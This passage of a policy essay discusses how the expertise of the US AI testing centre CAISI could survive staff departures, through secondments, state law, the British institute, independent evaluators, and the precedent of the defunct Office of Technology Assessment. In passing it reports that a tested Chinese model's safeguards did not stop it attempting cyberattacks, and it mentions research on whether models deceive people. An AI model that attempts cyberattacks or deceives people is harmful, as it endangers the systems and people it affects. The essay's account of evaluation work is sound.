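A university researcher on secondment keeps her permanent job, so she can refuse an improper instruction without risking her career. She can also return under a later president. But if she needs six months to learn the work, that takes up a quarter of a two-year secondment, and she takes her knowledge with her when she leaves. The agency can also end the arrangement early. The Institute for Progress considers secondments too piecemeal to sustain even a minimal CAISI. It wants Congress to create a NIST foundation that could use private money for fellowships. The foundation might offer better pay, though CAISI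 would then have to avoid taking money from the companies it tests.

Recruitment schemes depend on people wanting to join. The administration launched the Tech Force in December 2025 to hire technical staff, but it had hired only ten by late May, according to Defense One (2026).

State governments can employ some of the people who leave. California passed a law in 2025 that makes the largest AI developers publish their safety plans and report serious incidents to the state. State officials there can therefore demand information that CAISI can only request. However, they do not see classified intelligence, and the law does not make companies hand over unreleased models for testing.

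Congress could also override the states. A draft by Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan would write CAISI into law and displace many state AI laws, according to Roll Call. That might make a safety-minded official's federal office more secure but eliminate state jobs she could have moved to.

### Britain and independent evaluators

The British institute already preserves some of what CAISI's staff know, because the two organizations share research under a formal agreement. It also publishes its testing software, Inspect, for anyone to use, so an engineer who left CAISI could run the same kind of test in London or at a university.

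British cooperation has also kept a little of CAISI's work public. In July 2026, after the order to stop publishing, NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reported on a new Chinese model. Khanna's letter quotes its finding that the model's safeguards did not stop it from attempting cyberattacks. The White House may have allowed this report because it embarrassed a Chinese company, so its release is weak evidence that a joint report critical of an American model would also be published.

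The British staff seem to have more influence on developers. Transformer found that OpenAI's report on GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's on Mythos and Fable credited the British institute with discovering several vulnerabilities and CAISI with none. CAISI may have shared its findings privately, but outsiders cannot tell.

The British institute has no legal power to make American companies cooperate. The American government could also restrict the institute's access to models, since its export controls on Anthropic's models in June 2026 showed that it can limit foreigners' access. And the institute works for British ministers, who have no duty to warn Americans and might themselves lose interest in AI safety.

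Developers now also give model access to independent evaluators, such as METR, which measures how well AI agents work on their own, and Apollo Research, which studies whether models deceive people. A tester who joined one of these groups could keep working on loss of control, the subject that fits least well at CAISI. She could publish more than CAISI's staff can, within whatever limits the developer set. But the developer would decide whether to give her access, and she would have no classified intelligence about which abilities an enemy most wants.

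Private firms that work for the government can also have conflicts of interest. Scale can preserve the chemistry questions if CAISI's staff leave, but Meta, which builds its own AI models, bought almost half of Scale in 2025. Fenkell told FedScoop that the government had to analyse the results and make the policy decisions itself. It needs some testers of its own to do that well.

### The Office of Technology Assessment

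Congress stopped funding its own science advisory office, the Office of Technology Assessment, which closed in September 1995. Congress never managed to reopen it. It had created the office in 1972 under a board with equal numbers of Republicans and Democrats, and by the 1990s the office had about 140 permanent staff and a budget of roughly $22 million a year. Republicans won both houses in 1994 and wanted to cut Congress's own spending. Critics also complained that the office took too long over its reports and duplicated other people's work.

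After the Office of Technology Assessment closed, its last director, Roger Herdman, moved to the Institute of Medicine. Others also found work where their knowledge was useful, but they no longer worked as a team for Congress. Princeton University and later the Federation of American Scientists put the office's reports online, about 750 in all, and anyone can still read them. The reports give good answers to questions from the 1970s, 1980s and early 1990s, but a member of Congress who wanted to understand Mythos in 2026 needed experts to ask.

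Congress never repealed the 1972 law that created the Office of Technology Assessment, so supporters needed only funding to revive it. The House rejected a proposal for $2.5 million in 2018. A House committee approved $6 million the following year, but the final budget left it out. By then the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, had been assessing technologies for more than fifteen years and had set up a larger science team. In 2019 the National Academy of Public Administration recommended strengthening the existing agencies instead of reviving the old office. The Government Accountability Office's work gave Congress some of the advice it had lost, but also made it harder to argue for restoring the rest.

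Something similar could happen to CAISI. If its staff left and the NSA went on testing models for cyberattacks, a later president might conclude that the government already had an AI testing office. The tests for other dangers and the published results would then be hard to bring back.

In June 2026 the House science committee voted unanimously for the bill to write CAISI into law. A statute would make it harder for a president to abolish the centre or reverse its purpose. But the Office of Technology Assessment closed in 1995 because Congress stopped funding it, even though its statute was never repealed. The CAISI bill authorises $20 million, but Congress would still have to vote separately each year to provide the money.
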